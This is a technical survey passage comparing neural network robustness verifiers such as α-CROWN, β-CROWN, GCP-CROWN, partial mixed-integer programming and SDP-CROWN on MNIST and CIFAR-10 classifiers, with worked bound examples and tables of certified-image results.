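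They compared SLiR with α-CROWN and with two methods that choose their lines once and don't optimise them: LinSyn, which searches for good lines while it runs, and an example-guided method, which computes them in advance. The table shows how many of 100 images each method certified on convolutional MNIST networks at radius 8/255. The α-CROWN and SLiR scores are after optimisation, and a dash means that the program couldn't handle the function.

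| Activation | Attack limit | LinSyn | Example-guided | α-CROWN | SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 72 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| Swish | 86 | 76 | 74 | 47 | 76 |
| Mish | 92 | – | 28 | 6 | 66 |
| LiSHT | 95 | – | 11 | 9 | 86 |
| AtanSq | 88 | – | 16 | 3 | 25 |
| LogLog | 85 | 23 | – | – | 32 |

α-CROWN optimises its slopes, so we might expect it to beat methods that don't. It never certified more images than either of them here, and on Swish it certified 47 to LinSyn's 76. The reason is that α-CROWN has specially designed lines for only some activations and splits others into simpler operations. Mish, for example, is x · tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)). For x between −1 and 1, its output lies between −0.30 and 0.87. If we compute intervals for x and for the tanh term and multiply them as if they were independent, we get −0.87 to 0.87. Linear bounds handle the product better than intervals, but they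 also lose precision at each extra operation.

The extra operations also take time, because each one works like another layer and the time the backward pass takes grows with the square of depth. On the MNIST networks, α-CROWN took 16,172 seconds in total for Mish and 3,488 for GELU, while SLiR took 6,213 for Mish and 5,794 for GELU.

SLiR and α-CROWN perform much more similarly when α-CROWN has its own bounding lines for the activation function. On fully connected networks with sigmoid activations, each certified 33 of the 100 images, and with tanh SLiR certified 21 and α-CROWN 20. Much of the large difference on Mish and LiSHT therefore arises because α-CROWN's developers had not covered those functions. The absolute differences were smaller on the CIFAR-10 networks, where no method certified any image with LiSHT, although the attack had failed on 56.

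On smooth activations, the differences between verifiers can be small when every method has suitable bounding lines. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) compared its own verifier, Ti-Lin, with DeepCert and VeriNet on convolutional CIFAR-10 networks. Ti-Lin's certified radius was the smallest of the three by 0.1% on one sigmoid network and the largest by about 2% on another. These differences are too small to predict how the three methods would rank on a new network.

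### What residual networks have tested so far

Only a few of the rankings in the four views have been checked on residual networks. The best tested is the ranking of DeepPoly above CROWN-IBP, which a single study checked on six networks. Multi-neuron relaxations have been shown to beat DeepPoly on only one residual network, by just a few images. Neuton's single residual network adds one case for the order of IBP, DeepZ and DeepPoly. Luna's tests on CIFAR-100 compare two implementations of α-CROWN, so they don't rank it against any other method.

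The LP study, the seven-architecture benchmark of Li and colleagues, and the tests of OptC2V and FastC2V included no residual networks, and the SDP comparisons included no large ones. It is therefore unknown whether the LP's gain over CROWN grows with the number of residual blocks, as it grew with depth in ordinary MNIST networks, or whether IBP also overtakes CROWN on residual networks after certified training.

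An experiment with matched pairs of networks could answer both questions. Researchers would train each network with and without skip connections, keeping the layers, widths and training method the same, and repeat this from several random initializations. The pairs should range from about 4 to 34 layers and include normal, PGD and certified training. Researchers would then run IBP, CROWN-IBP, CROWN, α-CROWN, the LP and a multi-neuron verifier on every network, using the same images. They would choose radii that give similar attack success on every network, so that a network's fragility isn't mistaken for a weakness in the verifier.

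Each verifier would need to run twice, once with shared intermediate bounds and once with its own, to separate the effect of the final relaxation from that of the hidden layers. Bounds and running times should be recorded separately, with no time limit on at least the smaller networks. On those, an exact solver could also supply the true answer. Much of the software already exists. Ladner and colleagues note that auto_LiRPA supports residual connections, recurrent networks and Transformers. The LP would be the main obstacle, since its running time depends on the number of hidden neurons and ResNet18 has more than half a million.

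## Is the LP bound still expensive to reach, and does it still set the limit?

The LP verifier's long running times come mostly from the solver, not from the triangle relaxation itself. Since 2020, α-CROWN has matched the quality of LP bounds in a few seconds by adjusting the slopes of CROWN's lower lines on a GPU. On seven test networks, it certified as many images as a linear program built on the same intermediate bounds and was 15 to 360 times as fast. The limit on single-neuron relaxations still holds, but the strongest verifiers now exceed it by splitting the problem into cases. Researchers now disagree about how much time verifiers should spend on splitting and how much on tighter relaxations.

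### How α-CROWN improves its bounds

CROWN sets the slope α of each lower line y ≥ αz by a rule that uses only that neuron's own bounds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treated the slopes of all unstable neurons as variables and chose them to raise the bound on the margin. Their method has four steps:

1. Start with CROWN's slopes and run the backward pass, which gives a lower bound L on the margin.
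2. Compute how L would change with each slope. The backward pass consists mostly of matrix products, so the software that computes gradients for training networks can do this too.
3. Move every slope a small step in the direction that raises L. If a slope leaves the range from 0 to 1, put it back at the nearer end.
4. Run the backward pass again with the new slopes, and repeat.

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so L is a valid bound after each step and the program can stop at any time.

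In the worked example at the start, x lies in [−1, 2], a = ReLU(x) and b = x + 1, and CROWN bounded a − b/2 below by −1. With slope α, the lower bound is −α if α is at least 1/2, and 2α − 3/2 otherwise. Starting from CROWN's slope of 1, two steps of 0.2 give slopes of 0.8 and 0.6, with bounds of −0.8 and −0.6. The next step overshoots to 0.4, where the bound of −0.7 is worse but still valid. Smaller steps then lead to the best slope, 1/2, where the bound of −1/2 matches the LP bound.

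If the intermediate bounds are fixed, the best slopes give exactly the LP's optimum. α-CROWN can still give a tighter bound than this LP, because the intermediate bounds depend on the slopes in earlier layers, and its gradient steps tighten them too, which shrinks the triangle relaxations. An LP solver can't optimise the intermediate bounds this way, since the problem stops being linear once those bounds, l and u, are variables.

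Adding one more neuron to the example shows the effect. Its input is h = a − b/2 + 1/2, and the margin is h − ReLU(h) + 1/4. Since h is never negative, the true margin is always 1/4. CROWN's slope gives h a range from −1/2 to 1, so the neuron counts as unstable. An LP that uses this range gives a lower bound of −1/12 and fails to prove the margin positive. α-CROWN raises the lower end of the range to 0, which makes the neuron stable and the bound exactly 1/4.

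α-CROWN can't beat LP-ALL, which solves linear programs for the hidden neurons too. Both methods bound the first hidden layer exactly, because its inputs are linear in the pixels. For the second layer they use the same triangles, but LP-ALL finds the exact minimum over them and α-CROWN only a lower bound on that minimum. α-CROWN's triangles in the second layer are therefore at least as large, which can only loosen its bounds on the third, and the same argument carries on to the output.

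Xu and colleagues plotted the bounds for one example. An LP using CROWN's intermediate bounds gave a much tighter bound than CROWN, but α-CROWN soon gave a tighter bound still. An LP using α-CROWN's intermediate bounds was slightly tighter than α-CROWN.

### The same bounds without a solver

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) made the comparison on seven convolutional networks, most of them adversarially trained, from the study of the first-order SDP solver. It used 200 images per network, at radius 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of images certified, with average seconds per image in brackets. The three LP columns differ only in where the intermediate bounds come from.

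| Network | CROWN | LP, Fast-Lin bounds | LP, CROWN bounds | α-CROWN | LP, α-CROWN bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 1.0 (0.1) | 0.5 (16) | 3.5 (22) | 14.0 (2.7) | 14.0 (40) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 (0.5) | 14.5 (612) | 21.5 (941) | 21.5 (5.5) | 21.5 (977) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 43.5 (0.9) | 41.0 (1,361) | 45.0 (1,570) | 45.0 (4.0) | 45.0 (1,451) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 35.5 (0.6) | 35.0 (114) | 36.0 (123) | 36.0 (2.0) | 36.0 (122) |
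| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5 (0.7) | 41.5 (140) | 41.5 (147) | 42.0 (1.6) | 42.0 (152) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 23.5 (0.4) | 19.0 (84) | 24.0 (119) | 25.0 (2.3) | 25.0 (95) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.0 (0.5) | 36.5 (117) | 38.5 (126) | 38.5 (2.0) | 38.5 (127) |

LP-LAST is the LP with Fast-Lin's intermediate bounds. Plain CROWN certified at least as many images as LP-LAST on all seven networks and took less than a second, compared with 16 to 1,361 seconds for LP-LAST. CROWN matched or beat LP-LAST on certified images because LP-LAST's intermediate bounds are looser.

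Reaching the LP's optimum now takes little compute, but it helped little on the CIFAR-10 networks, where α-CROWN gained at most 1.5 points over CROWN. On the MNIST network, α-CROWN gained 13 points. Nearly all of that gain came from better intermediate bounds, since the LP with CROWN's intermediate bounds certified only 3.5%.

The table doesn't include LP-ALL, so it doesn't show how close α-CROWN comes to the limit LP-ALL sets. α-CROWN's bounds may be much looser, because optimising the intermediate bounds is a non-convex problem and gradient steps can end at a poor solution. Wang and colleagues also made the hidden neurons in a layer share one set of slopes, because a separate set for each would have been too many variables to optimise efficiently.

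### Thousands of cheap cases

Xu and colleagues designed α-CROWN for branch and bound and tested it on three robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks, Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244) and Deep (3,756). For each problem, the verifier had an hour to determine whether one particular wrong label could outscore the correct one. The best LP-based competitor, GNN-Online, uses a trained graph neural network to choose which neuron to split next.

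Xu and colleagues report that their verifier was about 10 times as fast as GNN-Online on Base, 4 times as fast on Wide and 20 times as fast on Deep. Within Base, it was 17 times as fast on the easy questions and 15 times as fast on the medium ones, but only twice as fast on the hard ones, where the share of timeouts fell from 15.6% to 13.0%. On Deep, the share of timeouts fell from 18.4% to 1.6%.

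On Wide, GNN-Online examined 389 cases on average and took about four seconds for each. The α-CROWN verifier examined 53,481 cases, 137 times as many, but finished sooner because each took about seven milliseconds.

The speed-up depended on optimising CROWN's slopes as well as bounding each case quickly. When Xu and colleagues split in large batches on the GPU but left the slopes unoptimised, their verifier was slightly slower than BaBSR, a basic LP-based verifier. With optimised slopes but no batches, it was 2 to 10 times as fast as BaBSR, and with both it was 4.5 to 44 times as fast.

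### What β-CROWN adds

When a verifier splits on a neuron's sign, the ReLU becomes linear in each case, and each case covers only part of the ball. α-CROWN uses the linear ReLUs but still minimizes the margin over the whole ball, which can prevent a proof. In an example from Xu and colleagues, two identical neurons both receive x, which lies in [−1, 1], and the margin is the first output minus the second, so it is always 0. Splitting both neurons creates four cases, two of them impossible. If the first neuron is off and the second is on, the margin becomes 0 − x, and its minimum over the whole range is −1. α-CROWN doesn't detect that this case is impossible, so it never proves that the margin is at least 0. Xu and colleagues had to call an LP solver to detect such cases.

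β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, puts the missing constraint into the margin as a penalty. For a case with z < 0 it adds βz to the margin, and for a case with z ≥ 0 it subtracts βz, where β is any number that isn't negative. Inside the case the extra term is never positive, so the minimum of the sum over the whole ball is still a valid lower bound for that case. Gradient ascent then adjusts each β along with the slopes. In the impossible case above, the first neuron contributes βx. With β = 1 the sum −x + x is 0 everywhere, and the proof succeeds.

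Wang and colleagues proved that, for fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes and penalties give the optimum of the LP with the split constraints, so the single-neuron ceiling still applies to each case. The verifier as a whole exceeds that ceiling because every split replaces a triangle with an exact line, and the worst bound over all the cases can be much better than the bound for the whole ball.

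Wang and colleagues also found that the faster option usually worked better after a split. Their program could recompute all the intermediate bounds, which would give tighter bounds for each case. On most networks, it did better when it computed them once at the start and then updated only the split neurons, which let it cover more cases with looser bounds.

Their tests also help separate the effect of the method from that of the hardware. On the Deep network, BaBSR averaged 2,751 seconds and timed out on 39% of questions. β-CROWN took 47 seconds on a single processor core and 5.7 on a GPU, with no timeouts. Replacing the LP solver therefore made verification 58 times faster, and moving to the GPU made it another 8 times faster. BaBSR's time comes from its own developers, whose machine may have been slower. β-CROWN also used a newer rule for choosing neurons, but this made little difference,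 since it took 6.1 seconds on the GPU with BaBSR's rule.

### Splitting against PRIMA and the SDP solver

A complete verifier that stops early works as an incomplete one, since the worst bound over its current cases is a valid bound. Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN this way on the seven networks above, with a three-minute limit. The entries again show the percentage certified, with the time in seconds in brackets.

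| Network | SDP | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 43.4 | 44.5 (136) | 70.5 (21) | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 32.8 | 38.0 (344) | 46.5 (32) | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 46.0 | 53.5 (44) | 54.0 (12) | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 39.6 | 41.5 (4.8) | 44.0 (5.8) | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 40.0 | 45.0 (4.9) | 46.0 (5.6) | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 39.6 | 37.5 (34) | 41.5 (50) | 53.0 |
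| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 47.8 | 48.5 (7.0) | 50.5 (5.9) | 57.5 |

β-CROWN certified the most images on every network. On the MNIST network it reached 70.5%, where α-CROWN without splitting had reached 14%. Its lead over PRIMA ranges from one image in 200 to 26 percentage points, and it used one processor core and a GPU while PRIMA used 20 cores and a GPU.

The SDP solver needs more than 20 hours per image, so Wang and colleagues copied its scores from the original study rather than run it on their 200 images. Small differences between its scores and those of other verifiers therefore mean little. On CNN-A-Adv-4, the SDP solver even scored below plain CROWN (40.0% against 41.5%), possibly because the images differed or the solver had not converged. A direct comparison of bounds is more convincing. On 100 random images for each of two networks, β-CROWN's bound after three minutes was always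 tighter than the SDP solver's after an average of 178 minutes.

Wang and colleagues also tested the nine networks used to evaluate kPoly, OptC2V and PRIMA. On MNIST ConvSmall, β-CROWN certified 72.7% in 7 seconds per image, while PRIMA certified 59.8% in 42 seconds. The attack limit was 73.2%. On the ResNet, both certified 24.8%, which was also the attack limit, so no verifier could certify more.

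β-CROWN also led by 8 to 19 points on the four fully connected MNIST networks, but splitting does not deserve all the credit. On these networks the program spent 80% of its time budget computing intermediate bounds with a mixed-integer solver on 16 threads, and split only afterwards.

### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that every true state of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxed region violate. The joint constraint z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 + x₁, which lowered the LP's bound from 3 to 2 in the k-ReLU example, is a cut. Other cuts use the on/off variables of the mixed-integer encoding. For instance, if two neurons can never be active together, their variables satisfy a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. These two neurons can be in different layers, whereas PRIMA's constraints only connect neurons within a layer.

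*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended β-CROWN to accept any such inequality. The resulting method, GCP-CROWN, gives each cut its own multiplier, and any nonnegative value keeps the bound valid, as with β. The commercial solver CPLEX generates the cuts on the CPU, with branching switched off, while the GPU splits cases. The cuts hold in every case because CPLEX derives them for the original problem, and the verifier adds new ones as they arrive. If none arrive, GCP-CROWN works like β-CROWN.

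The idea came from the unexpected finding that an ordinary mixed-integer solver, given α-CROWN's intermediate bounds, solved some questions that specialised verifiers could not, often with very little branching. Such solvers are usually slower than specialised verifiers. On oval21, a benchmark of 30 questions from the 2021 competition, the solver with these bounds verified 15 and β-CROWN's program verified 11. On a benchmark of 72 questions about residual networks, the solver verified 46 and β-CROWN's program verified 58. GCP-CROWN verified more than either on both benchmarks, with 23 on oval21 and 63 on the residual networks.

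Cuts helped mostly on a few hard questions. GCP-CROWN, which uses them, was the first verifier to solve all 100 questions on each of Base, Wide and Deep, averaging under five seconds. β-CROWN's average on Base was nearly 30 times as long, at 118 seconds, but 108 of those seconds came from three questions that each timed out after an hour. On the other 97, β-CROWN averaged about 10 seconds.

They helped more widely on the seven networks in the table above, raising the certified share by 1.5 to 6 points and closing 11% to 75% of the gap between β-CROWN's certified share and the upper bound from the attack. They closed the smallest fraction of the gap on CNN-B-Adv, where GCP-CROWN certified 48.5% and the upper bound is 65%.

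Adding constraints isn't always worth the extra time. MN-BaB, with its joint constraints, certified no more images than β-CROWN on the four of these networks where it ran. It took 3 to 12 times as long per image, with a limit of 600 seconds.

### Networks on which splitting stalls

Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, looked for networks on which more splitting time hardly helps. They ran α,β-CROWN, the program built around β-CROWN, on 100 images per network with time limits of 10, 30 and 2,000 seconds. On the MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, it certified 33%, 35% and 40% of the images, while the attack limit was 90%. On the one with eight layers of 200, the share certified rose from 35% to 37%.

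This is because the number of cases a program can examine grows in proportion to its time, but each extra split doubles the number it must examine. Two hundred times as much time therefore allows fewer than eight more splits along every branch. As in the benchmark of Li and colleagues, network size is a poor guide to difficulty. On the five-layer network, which has 500 ReLUs, neither the attack nor the verifier could settle half the images. On a ResNet with 107,496 ReLUs and certified training, the same program settled every image in two seconds on average.

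Liao and colleagues propose partial mixed-integer programming. Like LP-ALL, it computes bounds for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, but each time it encodes a few earlier neurons exactly and relaxes the rest. With K exact neurons, the solver has at most 2^K combinations to consider. In the fully connected networks, K is about 48 for the second layer, 21 for the third, and smaller for deeper ones. If K were zero, the method would be LP-ALL, so its bounds are at least as tight as LP-ALL's when the solver finishes.

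The choice of neurons matters a great deal. The method first solves the plain LP and checks how far each neuron's output in the LP's solution is from the true ReLU of its input. It then estimates how much correcting this error would change the bound. If the estimate is zero, encoding the neuron exactly gains nothing, so the program can leave it relaxed. On one layer of CNN-B-Adv, 10 neurons chosen this way tightened the bounds as much as 22 chosen by a rule taken from branch and bound, which doesn't use the LP's solution.

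The full verifier runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, then uses partial mixed-integer programming only on the images still undecided. The table shows the percentage of images that four approaches leave undecided. The PRIMA column is calculated from Wang and colleagues' results, and the others come from Liao and colleagues.

| MNIST network | Splitting alone, 2,000 s limit | PRIMA | Exact hidden bounds, then splitting | Partial mixed-integer |
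|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×100 | 50 | 33 | 13 | 13 |
| 8×100 | 58 | 39 | 21 | 15 |
| 5×200 | 46 | 21 | 9 | 8 |
| 8×200 | 54 | 29 | 16 | 8 |

The PRIMA figures cover 1,000 images and the rest only 100, but the two samples seem similar in difficulty. In Wang and colleagues' results on 1,000 images, the method in the fourth column leaves 14%, 20%, 13% and 18% undecided.

On these four networks, PRIMA beats splitting alone, even when splitting has up to 2,000 seconds per image. β-CROWN's lead over PRIMA depended on the mixed-integer bounds it started from. Liao and colleagues' verifier averaged 46 to 78 seconds per image, so bounds at least as tight as LP-ALL's are now practical on networks with up to 1,600 neurons. Those averages include the images that α,β-CROWN settled quickly, and the solver ran on 20 threads.

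The method also works on somewhat larger networks. On CNN-B-Adv, which has 16,634 ReLUs, it left 11% of images undecided after an average of 417 seconds, while splitting alone left 20% undecided after 373 seconds. Liao and colleagues could not run GCP-CROWN because they had no access to CPLEX. Zhang and colleagues tested GCP-CROWN on the same network but with different images, and it left 16.5% undecided at 58 seconds per image. Nobody has yet shown which of the two methods would certify more images in the same time.

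### When a tighter relaxation pays

If a proof requires k splits along every branch, the verifier has to bound 2^k cases. A tighter relaxation that makes m of those splits unnecessary divides the number of cases by 2^m, so it saves time if each case takes less than 2^m times as long. By this rough estimate, a relaxation that is 100 times slower has to eliminate about seven splits per branch to save time.

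Active Set, a GPU verifier that uses the same kind of relaxation as OptC2V inside branch and bound, fell short of this on Base. With the same rule for choosing neurons, it needed 42 times fewer cases than β-CROWN but took about 72 times as long for each, so it averaged 382 seconds against β-CROWN's 226. Each group used its own hardware, and timeouts affect both averages. Cuts and exact hidden bounds have an advantage here because the verifier computes them once and reuses them in every case.

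Splitting won on nearly all the convolutional networks, usually in seconds, and it gives a complete answer if it finishes. But it stalls on small networks with ordinary training, and adding cuts or tighter bounds on the hidden neurons improved it nearly everywhere, which supports working on tighter relaxations too. The published comparisons don't show how to divide the time between splitting and tightening, because the programs ran with different numbers of processor cores, different time limits and often different images.

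An equal-budget experiment could show whether time is better spent on splitting or on tightening the relaxation first. Every program would run on the same machine, with one GPU and perhaps 20 cores, on the same 1,000 images per network and with the same attack. Each image would get a fixed total time, from 10 to 2,000 seconds, and researchers would vary the share spent on tightening before splitting begins, from none to all of it. They would test cuts, joint constraints and partial mixed-integer bounds separately, keep the rule for choosing neurons the same, and record the lower bound over time as well as the final verdict. A best share near zero at every time limit would favor splitting, while a best share that rose with the limit would favor using extra time for tighter relaxations. The answer probably differs between networks. On the ResNet, no share could improve on a verifier that already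 reaches the attack limit in two seconds, while on the fully connected networks Wang and colleagues had already chosen a share of 80%.

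## Does the ranking change when perturbations are measured by Euclidean distance?

Nearly all the results so far come from tests that limit how much each pixel can change. Limiting the Euclidean length of the whole change instead can reorder the verifiers. On each of nine networks trained to react weakly to changes in their input, a verifier that only multiplies together one number per layer certified more images than α-CROWN. It also certified more than the LP verifier on all three networks where the LP ran. But it certified no images on five networks without that training.

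The Euclidean ball of radius ρ around an image contains every image whose squared pixel changes sum to at most ρ². An attacker can concentrate the changes in a few pixels or spread them over all of them. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that Euclidean balls also model changes in an image's content, which researchers produce by perturbing the input of a generative network.

### Why intervals fit a ball badly

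Suppose two neurons have inputs x₁ and x₂, and the point (x₁, x₂) can lie anywhere within distance 1 of the origin. We want an upper bound on ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). The true maximum is √2 (about 1.41), reached when both inputs equal 1/√2.

Linear bound propagation gives each neuron its own interval, here [−1, 1], and bounds each output above by (x + 1)/2. The two lines add up to

(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1.

The verifier maximises this over the disc, where (x₁ + x₂)/2 is at most 0.71, and returns 1.71. Over the whole square, where each input can take any value from −1 to 1, the same lines would give 2, which is the exact answer.

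The error on the disc comes from the constant term. ReLU(x) exceeds x/2 by |x|/2, so the constant must be at least (|x₁| + |x₂|)/2 everywhere in the region. That expression reaches 1 at the corners of the square but only 0.71 in the disc. α-CROWN can't correct the error, because it optimises only the lower lines. The LP verifier also returns 1.71, because its triangles have the same upper edges.

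The corners of the square are √2 times as far from the centre as the edge of the disc, and with n neurons the factor is √n. With 100 neurons, the true maximum is 10 and the interval method returns 5 + 50 = 55. Fitting the constant to the ball would reduce it from 50 to 5 and make the bound exact.

### One extra number per layer

SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes that α-CROWN finds and replaces only the constant. Suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on the sum of cᵢ·ReLU(xᵢ) over a ball with centre x̂ and radius ρ, and α-CROWN supplies the slopes gᵢ. Chiu and colleagues relaxed the search for the best constant to a semidefinite program and simplified its dual until only a formula was left:

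h = −½ [ λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + (1/λ) Σ φᵢ² ],  where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0).

Any positive λ gives a valid constant. In the example, bounding the sum from above is the same as taking cᵢ = −1 and gᵢ = −1/2, so each φᵢ is −1/2 and h = −½(λ + 1/(2λ)). With λ = 1, the constant shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The best choice, λ = 1/√2, reduces it to about 0.71, and the bound then equals the true maximum.

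SDP-CROWN adds a single parameter λ per layer and adjusts it by gradient ascent along with the slopes, whereas a full SDP verifier optimises a whole matrix. For one layer and a ball centred at zero, the new constant is the best possible and up to √n times smaller than the old one. No formula gives the improvement for other networks, so it has to be measured experimentally.

SDP-CROWN also uses a ball at each hidden layer. It computes the radius by multiplying ρ by the spectral norm of each weight matrix up to that layer. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. ReLUs add no factor because they never move two points further apart. The balls are therefore large when the spectral norms are large.

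### Verifiers that use only a Lipschitz constant

Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers gives an upper limit L on how far the scores can move per unit of change in the input. Any such limit is called a Lipschitz constant. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, show how it turns the gap between the two highest scores into a certified radius:

radius = gap / (√2 · L).

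With a gap of 1, the radius is 0.71 if L = 1 and 0.0014 if L = 500. Once L is known, certifying an image takes one run of the network. But the product is usually far too pessimistic, because it assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) describes two ways to reduce L. One is to compute it only for the neighbourhood of one input, which takes more time, and the other is LipSDP, which uses semidefinite programming. Li and colleagues put general Lipschitz bounds at the lowest level of their tightness scale.

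### Nine networks with small Lipschitz constants

Chiu and colleagues compared these methods on the first 200 test images for each of nine networks. The table gives the percentage certified, with average seconds per image in brackets. LipNaive is the plain product of spectral norms, computed once per network in at most 1.2 seconds.

| Network | Radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | LipNaive | SDP-CROWN | Attack limit |
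|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 1.0 | 1.5 (1.2) | 36 (302) | 41 (173) | 29 | 32.5 (2.5) | 54 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.3 | 0 (17) | 16 (257) | 19.5 (248) | 77.5 | 81.5 (12) | 84.5 |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 0.3 | 0 (66) | 0 (307) | 0 (309) | 77 | 79.5 (88) | 84 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 24/255 | 7.5 (3.8) | 20 (201) | 20 (210) | 39 | 49 (12) | 55.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 24/255 | 0 (8.7) | 3 (193) | 3 (290) | 33 | 49.5 (16) | 59.5 |
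| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 24/255 | 24.5 (5.8) | 35.5 (63) | 35.5 (96) | 36.5 | 42.5 (10) | 47 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 24/255 | 6 (4.4) | 17.5 (146) | 18 (225) | 33 | 43.5 (9) | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 24/255 | 22.5 (9.2) | 30.5 (133) | 31 (133) | 39.5 | 46 (25) | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 8/255 | 2.5 (47) | 5 (289) | 6 (286) | 47.5 | 63.5 (73) | 72.5 |

SDP-CROWN certified the most images on eight of the nine networks and took between 0.7 and 3.2 times as long as α-CROWN. LipNaive came second on those eight, ahead of programs that spent one to five minutes per image splitting the problem into cases. LP-ALL, which gives the tightest bounds possible with a single-neuron relaxation, ran on MNIST MLP, MNIST ConvSmall and CNN-C, where it certified 9%, 10% and 24.5% of images. LipNaive certified more on all three, although it only multiplies a few numbers together. LipSDP took up to two hours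 per network and never beat LipNaive by more than two percentage points.

MNIST MLP, the smallest network, is the exception. Splitting certified more images there than SDP-CROWN did. A full SDP verifier called BM-Full certified 53%, one percentage point below the attack limit, but it took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for the other eight networks.

The choice of networks favours LipNaive and SDP-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues retrained all nine networks with a loss that penalises large spectral norms, so that Lipschitz bounds could certify some inputs. Smaller norms tighten LipNaive's bounds and also help SDP-CROWN, whose balls grow with the same norms. The retraining also reduced accuracy, and the MNIST MLP misclassifies 21% of unaltered digits.

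### Networks trained without that constraint

Chiu and Zhang's earlier study, *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022), used three of the small MNIST networks of Salman and colleagues, with two layers of 100 neurons. It introduced BM-Full, which speeds up the SDP by storing a thin matrix with at most ten columns instead of the full one. The next table gives the number of images certified out of 1,000 that the network classified correctly, with seconds per image in brackets. CROWN and the Lipschitz verifier FastLip took less than 0.02 seconds per image.

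| Training and radius | FastLip | CROWN | LP-ALL | α,β-CROWN | BM-Full | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.5 | 27 | 46 | 232 (16) | 424 (159) | 696 (127) | 732 |
| PGD, 1.0 | 30 | 45 | 209 (8) | 672 (24) | 762 (47) | 774 |
| PGD, 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 11 (11) | 248 (138) | 411 (56) | 471 |
| Certified, 1.0 | 66 | 120 | 411 (16) | 641 (10) | 730 (218) | 755 |

In Chiu and Zhang's tests with Euclidean distance, the Lipschitz verifier again ranks last, as it does on Li and colleagues' scale, and CROWN and the LP rank above it in their usual order. The SDP verifier beat the splitting verifier, α,β-CROWN, in all nine tests, whereas β-CROWN certified more than a different SDP solver on all seven networks in Wang and colleagues' max-norm comparison. This reversal is less certain because Chiu and Zhang ran their experiments on an Apple laptop, and α,β-CROWN relies on a fast GPU for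 splitting.

BM-Full also depends on good intermediate bounds, which it takes from LP-ALL. On a network with nine layers of 100 neurons, the same SDP stayed tighter than the LP with these bounds but became looser without them.

Salman and colleagues had tested the same networks under the max norm, so we can check how much the norm affects the LP. On the normally trained network, it made little difference. LP-ALL certified 82%, 43% and 4% of the images that might be robust at three max-norm radii, and 79%, 32% and 8% at three Euclidean radii with similar attack limits. On the network with certified training, which used max-norm bounds, the share fell from 97% under the max norm to 54% under the Euclidean norm. Part of that drop may be because the Euclidean radius was harder, since the attack succeeded more often, but it suggests that training for one norm helps the LP much less under another.

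### Affine-image propagation

In November 2026, Chiu and colleagues tested a successor to SDP-CROWN, affine-image SDP-CROWN, on the same nine networks and on five others not trained for small Lipschitz constants. Among the nine, it certified 11.5 percentage points more than SDP-CROWN on MNIST MLP and 2 to 4 points more on the other eight.

These gains come from better slopes, despite the method's name. SDP-CROWN takes the slope of each upper line from α-CROWN, which fits it to an interval. If we centre the disc in the two-neuron example at (−1/2, −1/2), each input lies in [−3/2, 1/2] and the true maximum of the sum of outputs is 0.5. With the inherited slope of 1/4, the interval method returns 0.85 and SDP-CROWN returns 0.73. With a slope of 0 for both neurons, SDP-CROWN's formula gives exactly 0.5. The new method can find slopes like these because it optimises them freely by gradient ascent.

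The differences are much larger on the other five networks. The last column shows results for the new method with branch and bound added. The splitting programs had a time limit of 150 seconds. BICCOS is a version of β-CROWN that derives cutting planes from its own splits.

| Network | Radius | LipNaive | α-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | With splitting | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
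| MNIST, normal | 0.15 | 0 | 3 (2.3) | 30.5 (112) | 42 (8.4) | 69 (10) | 86.5 (27) | 98 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 0 | 0 (2.5) | 3.5 (147) | 33 (7.8) | 90.5 (4.4) | 96.5 (7.0) | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 8/255 | 0 | 5 (2.3) | 25 (104) | 34.5 (7.4) | 51.5 (21) | 61.5 (40) | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 0 | 0.5 (2.5) | 13.5 (123) | 9 (8.0) | 39.5 (25) | 49 (49) | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 32/255 | 0 | 0.5 (2.5) | 13.5 (116) | 14.5 (7.3) | 37.5 (21) | 42 (43) | 53 |

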